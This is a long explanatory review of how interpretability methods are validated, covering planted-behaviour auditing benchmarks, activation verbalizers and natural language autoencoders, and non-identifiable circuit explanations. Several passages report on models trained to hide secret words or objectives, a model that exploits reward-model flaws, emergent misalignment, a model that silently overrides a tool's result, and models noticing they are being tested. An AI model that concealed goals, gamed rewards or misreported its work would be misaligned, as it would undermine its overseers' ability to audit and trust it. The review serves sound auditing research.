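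AuditBench's results support part of this objection. With the less secretive models trained on documents, tools that examine activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With models trained on conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. The most successful prompting tool, text continuation with many prompts, also worked much better on models trained on documents, reaching 86.6% with the less secretive models and 82.6% with the more secretive ones. These models may be repeating descriptions they read in training.

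Varying the training method is therefore a useful prior-variation test for the benchmark itself. A tool that works on only one type of model may depend on how the researchers planted the behaviour. But training on conversations is narrow too, so similar results for both types wouldn't prove that a tool works on behaviours nobody planted. Some real problems arise from narrow fine-tuning, and a method that detects its traces would be useful for those.

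### A planted signal inside an ordinary study

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before explaining a network, in which researchers train similar networks that must use a known feature and check whether their method finds it. An ordinary study can include a smaller version of this test. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) investigates why a language model trained on bad advice in one area can start behaving badly in others. Nadaf identified directions in the model's activations that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one, as well as related directions in its weights.

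One hypothesis was that the model could move along such directions with almost no increase in its training loss, so that training did little to prevent the change. Near a minimum, the loss at distance $t$ rises roughly as

$$L(t) \approx c\,t^k$$

Doubling the distance multiplies the loss by 4 at an ordinary minimum, where $k = 2$, and by 16 at an unusually flat one, where $k$ might be 4. Nadaf estimated $k$ at about 2.00 for both the persona directions and random ones, which suggests no flat direction exists.

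A fitting procedure with an ordinary minimum built in would also return 2 every time. Nadaf therefore tested the procedure on an artificial loss with $k = 4$, and it returned 4.00. The procedure can detect a flat direction of this kind, which makes the negative result more convincing.

The artificial loss was a simple case, however, and the procedure could miss flatness in other cases. A loss of $0.01t^2 + t^4$ is also very flat, but the procedure would return a value close to 2 if it used distances well below 0.1, where the first term dominates. Nadaf's separate measurement of curvature helps to exclude this possibility for the persona directions, because the total curvature along them was about seven times that along random directions.

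Planting a signal took little effort here because Nadaf was testing a single measurement. That test doesn't validate the other steps, such as how Nadaf chose the persona directions. Nadaf relies on other controls for those. For example, removing the persona directions during training reduced the share of badly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no such effect. But removing the persona directions also removed the behaviour that the narrow training was supposed to teach, so this intervention did not isolate the broader misbehaviour.

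### Certainty and realism

These designs give researchers different kinds of ground truth. They know the whole algorithm when a compiler builds the network, and which part of the input the network must use when they change the dataset. When they plant a hidden behaviour, they know only what the model does. Nobody knows which components produce the flattery in an AuditBench model, so researchers can't use the benchmark to confirm a proposed circuit for it.

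| Design | What researchers know | How natural the network is | What it may favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microprocessor | Every component and its function | Not a neural network | Methods that assume separate modules |
| Tracr, TracrBench | The algorithm and the location of every variable | Standard architecture, very sparse weights | Methods that read single neurons |
| InterpBench | Which components matter when their states are swapped | Natural-looking weights, but small and with one task | Methods that intervene instead of using gradients |
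| Planted shortcuts | Which input region an accurate network uses | Ordinary networks, altered data | Methods that highlight conspicuous marks |
| AuditBench | The behaviour and how the model learned it | Large language model with narrow extra training | Methods that recover training text |

The most natural of these networks have the least detailed ground truth, but researchers could narrow the gap. Gupta and colleagues suggest training each network to follow many circuits at once, and assigning variables to directions instead of whole attention heads. Researchers could use such networks to test sparse autoencoders and alignment maps, which they can't test well with current InterpBench models. Lindner and colleagues suggest adapting Tracr to replace one part of a trained network with a compiled component. Researchers would then know exactly how that part works, while the rest of the network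 would still have the superposition and redundancy that training produces.

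## When a language model writes the explanation, whose knowledge does it report?

Most interpretability methods return directions, latents or highlighted pixels, which a person or another program must then interpret. A *verbalizer* is a language model that receives activation vectors from another model, the target, and describes them or answers questions about them in ordinary sentences. But the verbalizer has also learned many facts of its own, and these act as a prior on what it writes.

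### Putting an activation into a prompt

Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, works as follows:

1. Run the target on a text, such as one that ends with "United States", and record the last token's activation vector at one layer.
2. Give the verbalizer a prompt that contains a placeholder and asks for the currency of the country it stands for.
3. While the verbalizer processes the prompt, replace its internal state at the placeholder with the recorded vector.
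4. Let the verbalizer complete the prompt.

The language model that writes the explanation (the verbalizer) needs no training if it is a copy of the target, the network being explained. If it is a different model, researchers first have to learn a map from the target's activations to the verbalizer's. In Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), Pan and colleagues instead fine-tune the verbalizer on questions and answers about activations, and give it the vectors for all the input's tokens at once.

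Suppose the activation vector $h$ carries information about the subject $s$ of the text, but none about currencies. The probability that the verbalizer gives answer $a$ to question $q$ is then

$$P(a \mid h, q) = \sum_s P(s \mid h)\; P_{\text{verbalizer}}(a \mid s, q)$$

The first factor depends on the target's activation, but the second depends only on the verbalizer's training. If the vector clearly indicates the United States, the verbalizer will output "dollar" even if the target never learned which currency any country uses.

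### A reader without access to the activations

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether verbalizers do more than this. They asked six kinds of question from earlier work, such as which currency a country uses, which sport an athlete plays and which constellation a star belongs to. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in the first 20 tokens. As a baseline, they gave the same language model the original text and the question, but no activations.

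| Method | What it receives | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIT | Activations of all tokens | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | Activation of one token | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text-only baseline | The input text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The baseline matched or beat both Patchscopes and LIT on average, even though the scoring favored Patchscopes. Researchers inserted the vector into each of the verbalizer's layers in turn and counted the question as solved if any of the resulting answers was right. LIT did significantly better than the baseline on both questions about athletes for Llama, but worse on the question about which country a food comes from.

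The target and the verbalizer were copies of the same model and had learned the same facts, so a correct answer could have come from either. The benchmark therefore can't show whether LIT used the target's knowledge or only the verbalizer's.

The text-only explanation requires the activations to contain the input text, so Li and colleagues also tested whether they do. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations at layer 15 of Llama, then gave a language model only the reconstructed text and the question. When the reconstruction used the activations of all tokens, the language model also averaged 0.64. With a single token's activation, the best version averaged about 0.31, somewhat below Patchscopes. But Patchscopes averaged only about 0.1 when it was also limited to one source layer and one attempt.

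### Facts that only one model has learned

To separate the target's knowledge from the verbalizer's, Li and colleagues invented people and gave each a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, kind of music and board game. They fine-tuned the target on biographies of these people and interviews with them, but did not show these texts to the verbalizer. In one version of the data, the attributes fit the names, as when someone with a typically Italian name comes from Italy. LIT named the right country for 72% of these people. When they shuffled the attributes among the people and trained a new target on the shuffled data, LIT's accuracy fell to 3%.

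The target model had learned the shuffled facts, but the verbalizer's answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones. The verbalizer therefore seems to have read the name from the activations and inferred the attributes from stereotypes.

In a third version, both the names and the attributes were fantasy words. Li and colleagues varied which of the two models had learned the facts. The table shows their results averaged over the six attributes.

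| Which model had learned the facts | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Both | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Verbalizer only | 0.27 | 0.37 |

A verbalizer that reported the target's knowledge would score well in the top row and zero in the bottom row, where the target lacks the facts in question. Both methods score above zero in the bottom row. Lucky guesses probably explain part of these scores, because the later experiments used at most ten possible answers per attribute.

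The zeros in the top row are weaker evidence. The right answers were words absent from the verbalizer's training data, so it might have been unable to produce them even if the activations encoded them. The activations may also have contained little information about the answers, since a linear probe trained on them averaged only 0.25 on people left out of its training data. The shuffled data avoid the problem of unfamiliar words because the foods and countries were real.

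Li and colleagues used small models and mostly tested factual questions. They recommend choosing inputs on which the target and the verbalizer would give different answers, and checking whether the target's activations change what the verbalizer writes.

### Rebuilding the activation from the text

Training a verbalizer on questions and answers requires examples in which researchers already know what an activation encodes. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present a method from Anthropic that doesn't need such labels. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has the same basic structure as a sparse autoencoder, but the code in the middle is a passage of English. A verbalizer $V$ turns the activation vector $h$ into a text $t$, and a second language model, the reconstructor $R$, turns the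 text back into a vector:

$$t \sim V(h), \qquad \hat h = R(t), \qquad \text{error} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2$$

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to produce texts with a low reconstruction error.

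A low error shows that the text contains enough information for the reconstructor to find roughly the right vector. It doesn't show that the text is true, or even that a person could understand it. Suppose the verbalizer replaced every text $t$ with a different text $\pi(t)$, according to a fixed one-to-one code, and the reconstructor reversed the code before reading. The result would be

$$R\big(\pi^{-1}(\pi(t))\big) = R(t)$$

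The error would stay the same, even though every sentence might now be false. As with the rotated latents on the colour circle, the training objective is equally satisfied by each of these solutions, so the choice between them has to depend on something else.

An NLA's explanations stay readable mainly because of how its training starts. Before reinforcement learning, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ask Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and describe the features a language model would use to predict the next words. They train the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions. During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to this starting style. In some early runs without the descriptions, the text became garbled while the explained variance rose, as the argument about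 codes would suggest.

After this preparation, the explained variance was typically 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The finished models don't seem to rely on a secret code, because the reconstruction became only slightly worse when the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French.

But the explanations often contained false claims about the input. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true. Deleting true claims increased the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, which suggests that training should gradually remove the false ones. In Anthropic's training runs, however, the rate of false claims stayed roughly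 flat.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also note that no one can tell which part of a vector led to which part of an explanation, and that the verbalizer can draw conclusions that the vector doesn't contain. They concede that a language model given the whole input would probably do well on their tests of whether explanations become more informative, the same problem Li and colleagues found in earlier benchmarks. They use these tests only to compare NLAs with each other.

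An NLA has one advantage over a verbalizer that answers questions. Asking a verbalizer whether a model represents the user as Russian already suggests an answer, which the verbalizer could repeat or elaborate. An NLA receives the same general prompt every time, so a description that mentions Russian is harder to dismiss as a guess prompted by the question.

### Starting from false descriptions

The descriptions written by Claude are part of the method's prior. Zhang and Turner (2026) varied them in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?* while keeping the target model, Qwen2.5-7B, fixed. In one experiment, they ended every description with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to repeat it, but reinforcement learning removed it completely within the first 100 of about 780 steps. When they instead asked Claude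 to weave a love of Carthage into its descriptions, mentions of the city fell to 0.6% of explanations within 200 steps.

This is reassuring, but these additions were easy to remove. The explanations have a length limit, and words that are the same for every activation take up space without helping the reconstructor.

In another experiment, Zhang and Turner asked Claude for descriptions that were related to the text but false. Claude Opus 4.8 later judged how many of the verbalizer's claims were true of the text.

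| Starting descriptions | Explained variance, start | Explained variance, end | True claims, start | True claims, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs reconstruct the activations almost equally well, but one makes about ten times as many true claims as the other. A researcher who saw only the explained variance would have little reason to prefer either. Reinforcement learning also made the normal version less truthful, although its reconstructions improved.

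Zhang and Turner suggest two reasons why false text can work so well. First, Claude nearly always quoted the text's last word correctly, even when told to write nonsense, and the last word seems to matter most. An NLA that started only from the final paragraph of each description, which deals with the last word, reached an explained variance of 0.67. Second, false claims can vary with the text in a regular way, and a reconstructor can learn that pattern as easily as a true description.

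The problem may be less severe for larger models. Zhang and Turner trained on a fifth as many documents as Anthropic used for the same model. In Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details were true. Its explained variance was 0.61, lower than in either of Zhang and Turner's NLAs, so again better reconstruction did not go with more truthful text.

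### Rewarding a distribution of activations

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) also found that explanations became less reliable during training. They trained NLAs for three open models and tracked an index that combines the number of writing defects with the share of claims the source text doesn't support. The index and the explained variance rose together as training progressed, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96.

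The explanations became more useful at the same time. Using only explanations from Anthropic's four released NLAs, a language model could pick out the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Yet between 76% and 93% of the claims in these explanations had no support in the source text. For a text that gave a singer's real name, one explanation contained three different invented names, but it still conveyed that the text was about someone's real name.

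A claim without support in the text can still be true of the network. If a network has prepared the rhyme "rabbit" before writing it, an explanation that mentions a rabbit describes the network correctly, but a judge who sees only the preceding text would mark it as unsupported. Lek and colleagues therefore measure whether an explanation agrees with the input, not whether it agrees with the network's computation.

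They also identified information that the usual reward ignores. If $h$ and its reconstruction both have length one, and $\mu$ is the average of all the activation vectors that would lead to the same text, the lowest achievable average error is

$$2 - 2\lVert \mu \rVert_2$$

The lowest possible error depends only on the average of the activations that fit the text. Suppose the activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the text correctly describes it as horizontal. The remaining candidates, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), average to zero, so the lowest error is 2, the same as without any text, and the verbalizer gets no reward for ruling out half the possibilities.

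Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the text, and rewards texts that help it remove the noise. Suppose the true vector is (1, 0), and the noisy copy is 0.71 times this vector plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.71 in each direction. If the copy is (0.5, 0.5), the candidates (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a probability of about 40%. The word "horizontal" rules out (0, 1) and raises the probability of the true vector to about 80%. The squared error of the best estimate falls from 0.58 to 0.15, so the verbalizer is now rewarded for using the word.

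The table compares Flow-NLA with Lek and colleagues' own runs of the original method, in percent.

| Target | Unsupported claims, original | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Continuation identified, original | Continuation identified, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7 | 71.9 | 97.6 | 96.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8 | 60.8 | 96.2 | 96.2 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3 | 72.8 | 96.0 | 95.4 |

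Flow-NLA prevented most of the increase in unsupported claims and kept nearly all of the usefulness, but most claims were still unsupported. It still rewards anything that helps predict the activation, whether or not it is true. The four-vector example shows that the original objective misses some information, but it doesn't explain why rewarding that information should reduce false claims. The evidence that it does comes from the experiment, which used a language model as the judge.

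### Secret words and hidden aims

Verbalizers have a better chance to show that they can report something the target has learned when researchers plant that knowledge in it. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used "Taboo" models, which other researchers had fine-tuned to conceal a secret word, with 20 for each of four original models. They subtracted the original model's activation vector from the fine-tuned model's for the same prompt, and gave the difference to a natural language autoencoder (NLA) that Anthropic had trained only on the original model. The NLA's text revealed the secret word for most of the Taboo models. The most informative tokens came before the user's prompt, so the fine-tuned model did not have to generate any text. Training the NLA further on activation differences improved the results,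 including for held-out secret words.

A difference between two activations is an unusual input for an NLA, so Blasi Núñez and colleagues first checked whether the verbalizer handles vector arithmetic sensibly. They used analogies such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman", which should give "queen". When the activations came from the word's own token, 80–87% of the descriptions named the expected word, and almost none named the subtracted one. In cases where the last added word alone never produced the expected word, the combined vector still did 77–82% of the time.

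The Taboo result partly answers Li and colleagues. The verbalizer could not have learned a particular model's secret word from its own training, so this information must have come from the activations. But the verbalizer could already produce that word, unlike the fantasy words in Li and colleagues' test. Together, the experiments suggest that a verbalizer can report which familiar concept is present, but may answer from its own knowledge when asked for a fact about that concept. Narrow fine-tuning also tends to leave a strong trace in activation differences, so ordinary hidden knowledge could be harder to recover. On models that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice, the NLAs did better than a method without access to activations but worse than the best existing methods.

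Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried a harder task with the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit flaws in reward models. An automated investigator had to find the common cause of the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Without access to the training data, the investigator succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other tools, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

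The source of this knowledge is less clear than in the Taboo experiment. The verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, which had been trained on invented documents about reward-model flaws. Its mentions of these flaws could therefore come from its own weights. NLAs at a later layer did not produce the relevant terms, which suggests that the activations also contributed. The distinction may not matter much to an auditor, since both the weights and the activations come from the model under investigation, but it does matter for any claim about what the model was representing while it wrote a particular recipe.

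### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that even an accurate reconstruction doesn't support claims about how the model uses a state, which are what people want from an explanation. They imagine a description that first lists words that activate a state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then claims that the model uses this state to break bad news gently. The listed words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the vector. If so, deleting the claim, or replacing it with a false one that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would barely change the score. An intervention could distinguish the two claims, because if the state softens bad news, suppressing it should make the model's replies blunter.

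Anthropic's deletion experiment doesn't resolve this objection, because it covered only claims about the input text. False claims on a related topic also helped reconstruction more than unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld infer from this that claims help reconstruction by being close to the right region of activation space, and that truth helps only because true claims are usually closest.

Several of the NLA successes are compatible with this critique because they required only identification. In the secret word task, for example, naming the word is enough. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply began. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data, which they confirmed by finding examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in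 the original language.

Other cases needed more interpretation. In one, a calculation tool returned 492, but the model reported its own correct answer of 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations referred to deception at the token where the model gave its answer, but not before. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and was not planning to deceive. That may be right, but the reconstruction score can't distinguish this reading from planned deception. A separate analysis of the model's internal connections confirmed only that the model relied more on its earlier calculation than on the tool's result.

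Researchers can also intervene by editing the explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and related words throughout an explanation, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The model then stopped ending its couplet with "rabbit" and ended it with "mouse" or a rhyme for it about half the time. In another test, they changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in explanations of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the model gave more odd numbers, as the user had asked. Šekrst and Geld accept that these states influence the output. But the added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as if the prompt had mentioned a penalty. The experiment doesn't show whether the original state was a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards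 certain numbers.

The disagreement matters most for claims that nobody can check directly. Anthropic reports that NLA explanations suggested Claude was representing its situation as a test on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. The rate rose or fell as expected when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered the model's activations towards or away from the idea of being tested, and it tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. So the explanations track something that differs between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial wording or the format of a benchmark could respond in the same way. Researchers could separate these possibilities by using realistic prompts that openly announce a test and artificial-looking prompts from real users.

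## Can incompatible explanations pass the same tests?

When several answers fit the evidence equally well, as with the true and false texts of natural language autoencoders, statisticians call it a failure of *identifiability*. A model's parameters are identifiable if different values always lead to different distributions of the data:

$$\theta \neq \theta' \;\Longrightarrow\; P_\theta \neq P_{\theta'}$$

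In the network with a duplicated input, the sum of the two weights is identifiable from the data, but the split between them is not. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet et al., 2025) extends the term to explanations, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the standards a researcher has fixed in advance.

Several explanations can be compatible, for example when one describes single neurons and another describes whole layers. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they describe the same behaviour in the same kind of terms but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

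### Searching a tiny network exhaustively

Méloux and colleagues trained networks so small that they could check almost every candidate. One network computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They searched it in two ways:

- *Circuit first.* They deleted some of the neurons and connections and kept the remaining circuit if it still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to assign a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron so that the gates' values matched the neurons' activations.
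- *Algorithm first.* They wrote XOR as a logical formula and looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. They kept a mapping from formula to neurons if its interchange-intervention accuracy was 100%.

The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. The algorithm-first search tried only two formulas and found 159 perfect mappings, with at least one for each.

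They then repeated the searches on many networks and varied the size and training.

| Change | Circuit-first explanations | Algorithm-first explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers grow from 2 to 5 neurons | Median rises from 38 to 910,000 | Median rises from 8 to 3,700 |
| The network learns several gates at once | Fewer, up to about four gates | Fewer, up to about four gates |
| Training continues to a lower loss | No significant change below a loss of 0.1 | Slightly fewer formulas fit at 0.00001 or below |
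| Training inputs contain noise | Fewer circuits, but more explanations in total | No significant change |

In the size experiment, no network had exactly one circuit-first explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect mapping. The search skipped the densest circuits, so the circuit-first counts are too low. Even some untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate had several explanations.

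Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, it can be combined with each of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits.

Some of the explanations counted hardly differ. For one XOR network, the four formulas that fit included "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)". By De Morgan's law, these are the same computation with 0 and 1 swapped at the intermediate steps, and they fit the same neurons. Other explanations really do disagree about where the network computes "at least one", because that value could be in either of two neurons.

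### Two explanations of one circuit

One circuit in that network had 24 valid interpretations, including the following pair. Call the neurons in its first hidden layer P and Q, and those in its second R and S. Both interpretations agree on these four:

- P is 1 unless both inputs are 1.
- Q is 1 only if both inputs are 0.
- R is "if P, then Q", so it is 0 only when P is 1 and Q is 0.
- S is "P or Q".

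Under one explanation, the output is "not R", so S plays no part, while under the other it is "S and not R".

| Inputs | P | Q | R | S | Not R | S and not R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns are identical. The formulas differ only when R and S are both 0, and no input produces that combination. The task has only these four inputs, so we can't tell the formulas apart by running the circuit on others.

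An intervention can distinguish the two interpretations. Suppose a researcher runs the circuit on (0, 1) but replaces the activation of S with its value from (1, 1). R and S are then both 0, so "not R" predicts an output of 1, while "S and not R" predicts 0. Both interpretations passed the circuit-first search because it compares gates with activations only on ordinary inputs. A researcher who prefers short formulas would choose "not R", but this would be wrong if the swap changed the output to 0. The circuit's actual output isn't limited to 0 and 1, so it could also end up near 0.5, in which case neither formula describes the circuit well.

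### Explanations as surrogates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a *surrogate*, a simpler model that stands in for the network when someone asks certain questions about it. If $\mu$ is the distribution of questions and $D$ measures the error of an answer, the risk of an explanation $e$ is its average error:

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\; e\text{'s answer to } q)\big]$$

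The task is identifiable if only one explanation in the allowed class has the lowest risk, apart from differences the researcher considers harmless. If the questions are the four XOR inputs, "not R" and "S and not R" both have a risk of zero. If one question in five is the swap, and the output is clearly 0 or 1, one of them gets the swap wrong and has a risk of 0.2. The network is the same in both cases, so whether its explanation is identifiable depends on which questions the researcher asks.

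The paper separates four failures that people often group together as "fragility". The examples below come mostly from experiments described earlier.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Chance or too little data affects the result | Apparent brain responses in a dead salmon |
| Misspecification | Even the best allowed explanation fits poorly | Explaining a sepia tint by selecting patches of the image |
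| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | The two readings of the XOR circuit |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The study measures something other than what it claims | Using a probe's accuracy as evidence that a network uses a property |

Researchers can reduce estimation error by collecting more data, and they can detect misspecification when the remaining risk is high. Neither method helps with non-identifiability, because every candidate explanation can have a risk of exactly zero.

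Non-identifiability has two sources. In *underspecification*, the evidence is insufficient to choose between explanations, as with the XOR circuit before the swap. In *overdetermination*, the network contains several mechanisms that can each produce the behaviour alone. For example, the network described earlier copies its input into nodes A and B, and either node can switch on the output.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests restricting the class of explanations to reduce underspecification, and using more targeted interventions to deal with overdetermination. But restricting the class adds a prior assumption rather than evidence, so when researchers can run another experiment, as with the XOR circuit, that is the better remedy for underspecification too.

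### Many circuits in language models

Similar results have appeared in pretrained language models. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that identify the indirect object of a sentence. After finding one circuit, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit chose the right name every time.

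Each circuit also seems necessary. When Chen and colleagues removed the smaller circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing between two names. Yet the removal left 1,193 of the other circuit's 1,289 connections in place. A researcher who had found only one circuit could have presented it as both sufficient and necessary.

Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 spreads the task over many partly redundant mechanisms that work together in normal operation. The experiment doesn't fully establish this, because setting about 96% of the connections to zero puts the network in a state that no sentence produces. A circuit that works alone may not be one that the intact network relies on. The search also chooses among roughly 32,500 connections and rewards circuits whose removal breaks the task. Running the same search on an untrained GPT-2 would show how much of the solution the search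 itself can supply. Sutter and colleagues used this kind of test to show that nonlinear alignment maps can supply a solution themselves.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested groups of 12 neurons, small enough to try all 4,096 subsets. One of the two-step questions asked, in effect, for the enemy of the main character of *The Lion King*, so the model had to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' activations with those from a question that asked only for the main character. Across three small language models, this made the intermediate answer (here "Simba") more likely than the correct one in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, replacing either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough to do this.

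These subsets need not be separate mechanisms. Yavuz found that the neurons' effects roughly add up. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the model's preference for "Scar" by 1, and that preference starts at 3.5. Any four neurons are then enough to change the answer, and the group contains three separate sets of four. If the preference starts at 6.5, it takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven must overlap. An exploratory result in the study matches this pattern. Separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases in which the model was less sure of its answer, but in only 4 of 13 in which it was more confident. In the 12-neuron example, one explanation covers all the subsets, because the answer changes whenever the neurons' combined effect is large enough.

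Circuits may also differ because they explain different inputs. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits from variants of one task can overlap little and work poorly on the other variants' examples. It suggests that a model may handle examples with the same task label in different ways. Such circuits are compatible if each comes with a description of the inputs it covers.

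### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Some researchers take the pragmatic view that an explanation is good if it helps people predict and control the network, so two different explanations can be equally good. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, which physicists can write in a Lagrangian or a Hamiltonian form. The two forms describe different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that a feature can remain useful for control even when its interpretation as part of a mechanism fails.

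The pragmatic view works well when the candidate explanations agree about everything the user wants to do. In the network with nodes A and B, an explanation that mentions only A is enough for an engineer who wants to switch on the output. It isn't enough for preventing that output, because B will still produce it after A is disabled. The pragmatic view therefore still needs tests that distinguish between explanations, but only for the intended uses.

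*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself takes a pragmatic position, provided that researchers state their questions and compare the results with a null. Otherwise, an explanation might look useful even though one from a random network would have done just as well. The paper also argues that people who believe a network has one true algorithm need identifiability even more, since they can't claim to have found it while other algorithms fit equally well.

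### Looking for disagreement

Explanations that pass the same test may still differ outside it. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that the circuits found under different but defensible analysis choices were not functionally interchangeable. A researcher can compare two such explanations by finding a case where their predictions differ and running the network in that case, as with the swap in the XOR circuit.

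Testing explanations on new inputs can distinguish between them without intervening on the network. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the examples used to find a circuit with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, and that some explanations look correct only on the data used to find them. If an explanation fails on new inputs, it may be wrong, or the network may process those inputs through a different mechanism.

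Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, compared explanations of three models that predict whether a protein binds to a stretch of DNA. Five methods ranked the positions in each sequence by importance. The average correlation between rankings was below 0.4 for every pair of methods. Zhou, Huang and Li then used two kinds of evidence to judge between the methods.

The first test masked the positions that each method ranked highest and measured how quickly the prediction changed, to check whether the method had found what the model uses. The second test compared the highlighted positions with known binding sites, to check whether the explanation matched the biology. For CTCF, a protein with a long and distinctive binding site, every method usually found at least half of the site in one of the models. For the proteins SP1 and TBP, nearly all the explanations missed the binding site.

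A model could make good predictions for SP1 from the general composition of the DNA, and a correct explanation would then miss the binding site too. In the masking test for SP1 and TBP, masking the top-ranked positions had little effect on that model's predictions whichever method chose them, so the methods don't seem to have found what the model relies on either. It may rely on weak evidence spread over the whole sequence, which a ranking of single positions describes poorly.

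### Formal tests of circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests. Three of them are strict:

- *Equivalence.* The circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better on a random example. The test allows the probability to differ from one half by up to 0.1.
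- *Independence.* After removal of the circuit, the rest of the network's performance should reveal nothing about how the full model performs on the same example.
- *Minimality.* Every connection in the circuit should matter. The test compares the effect of removing it with the effect of removing a connection from a random path added to the circuit.

They applied these tests to six published circuits. Two were in networks compiled with Tracr, where the right circuit is known.

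| Circuit | Network | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr programs | Compiled | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing code documentation | Small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

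The failures do not mean the circuits are arbitrary. The two GPT-2 circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. But Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the indirect-object circuit, and about half from the circuit for years, with little effect on how well either circuit matched the model.

Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than it looks, because it means only that the test did not detect a difference. Passing is easier with a small dataset, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real difference.

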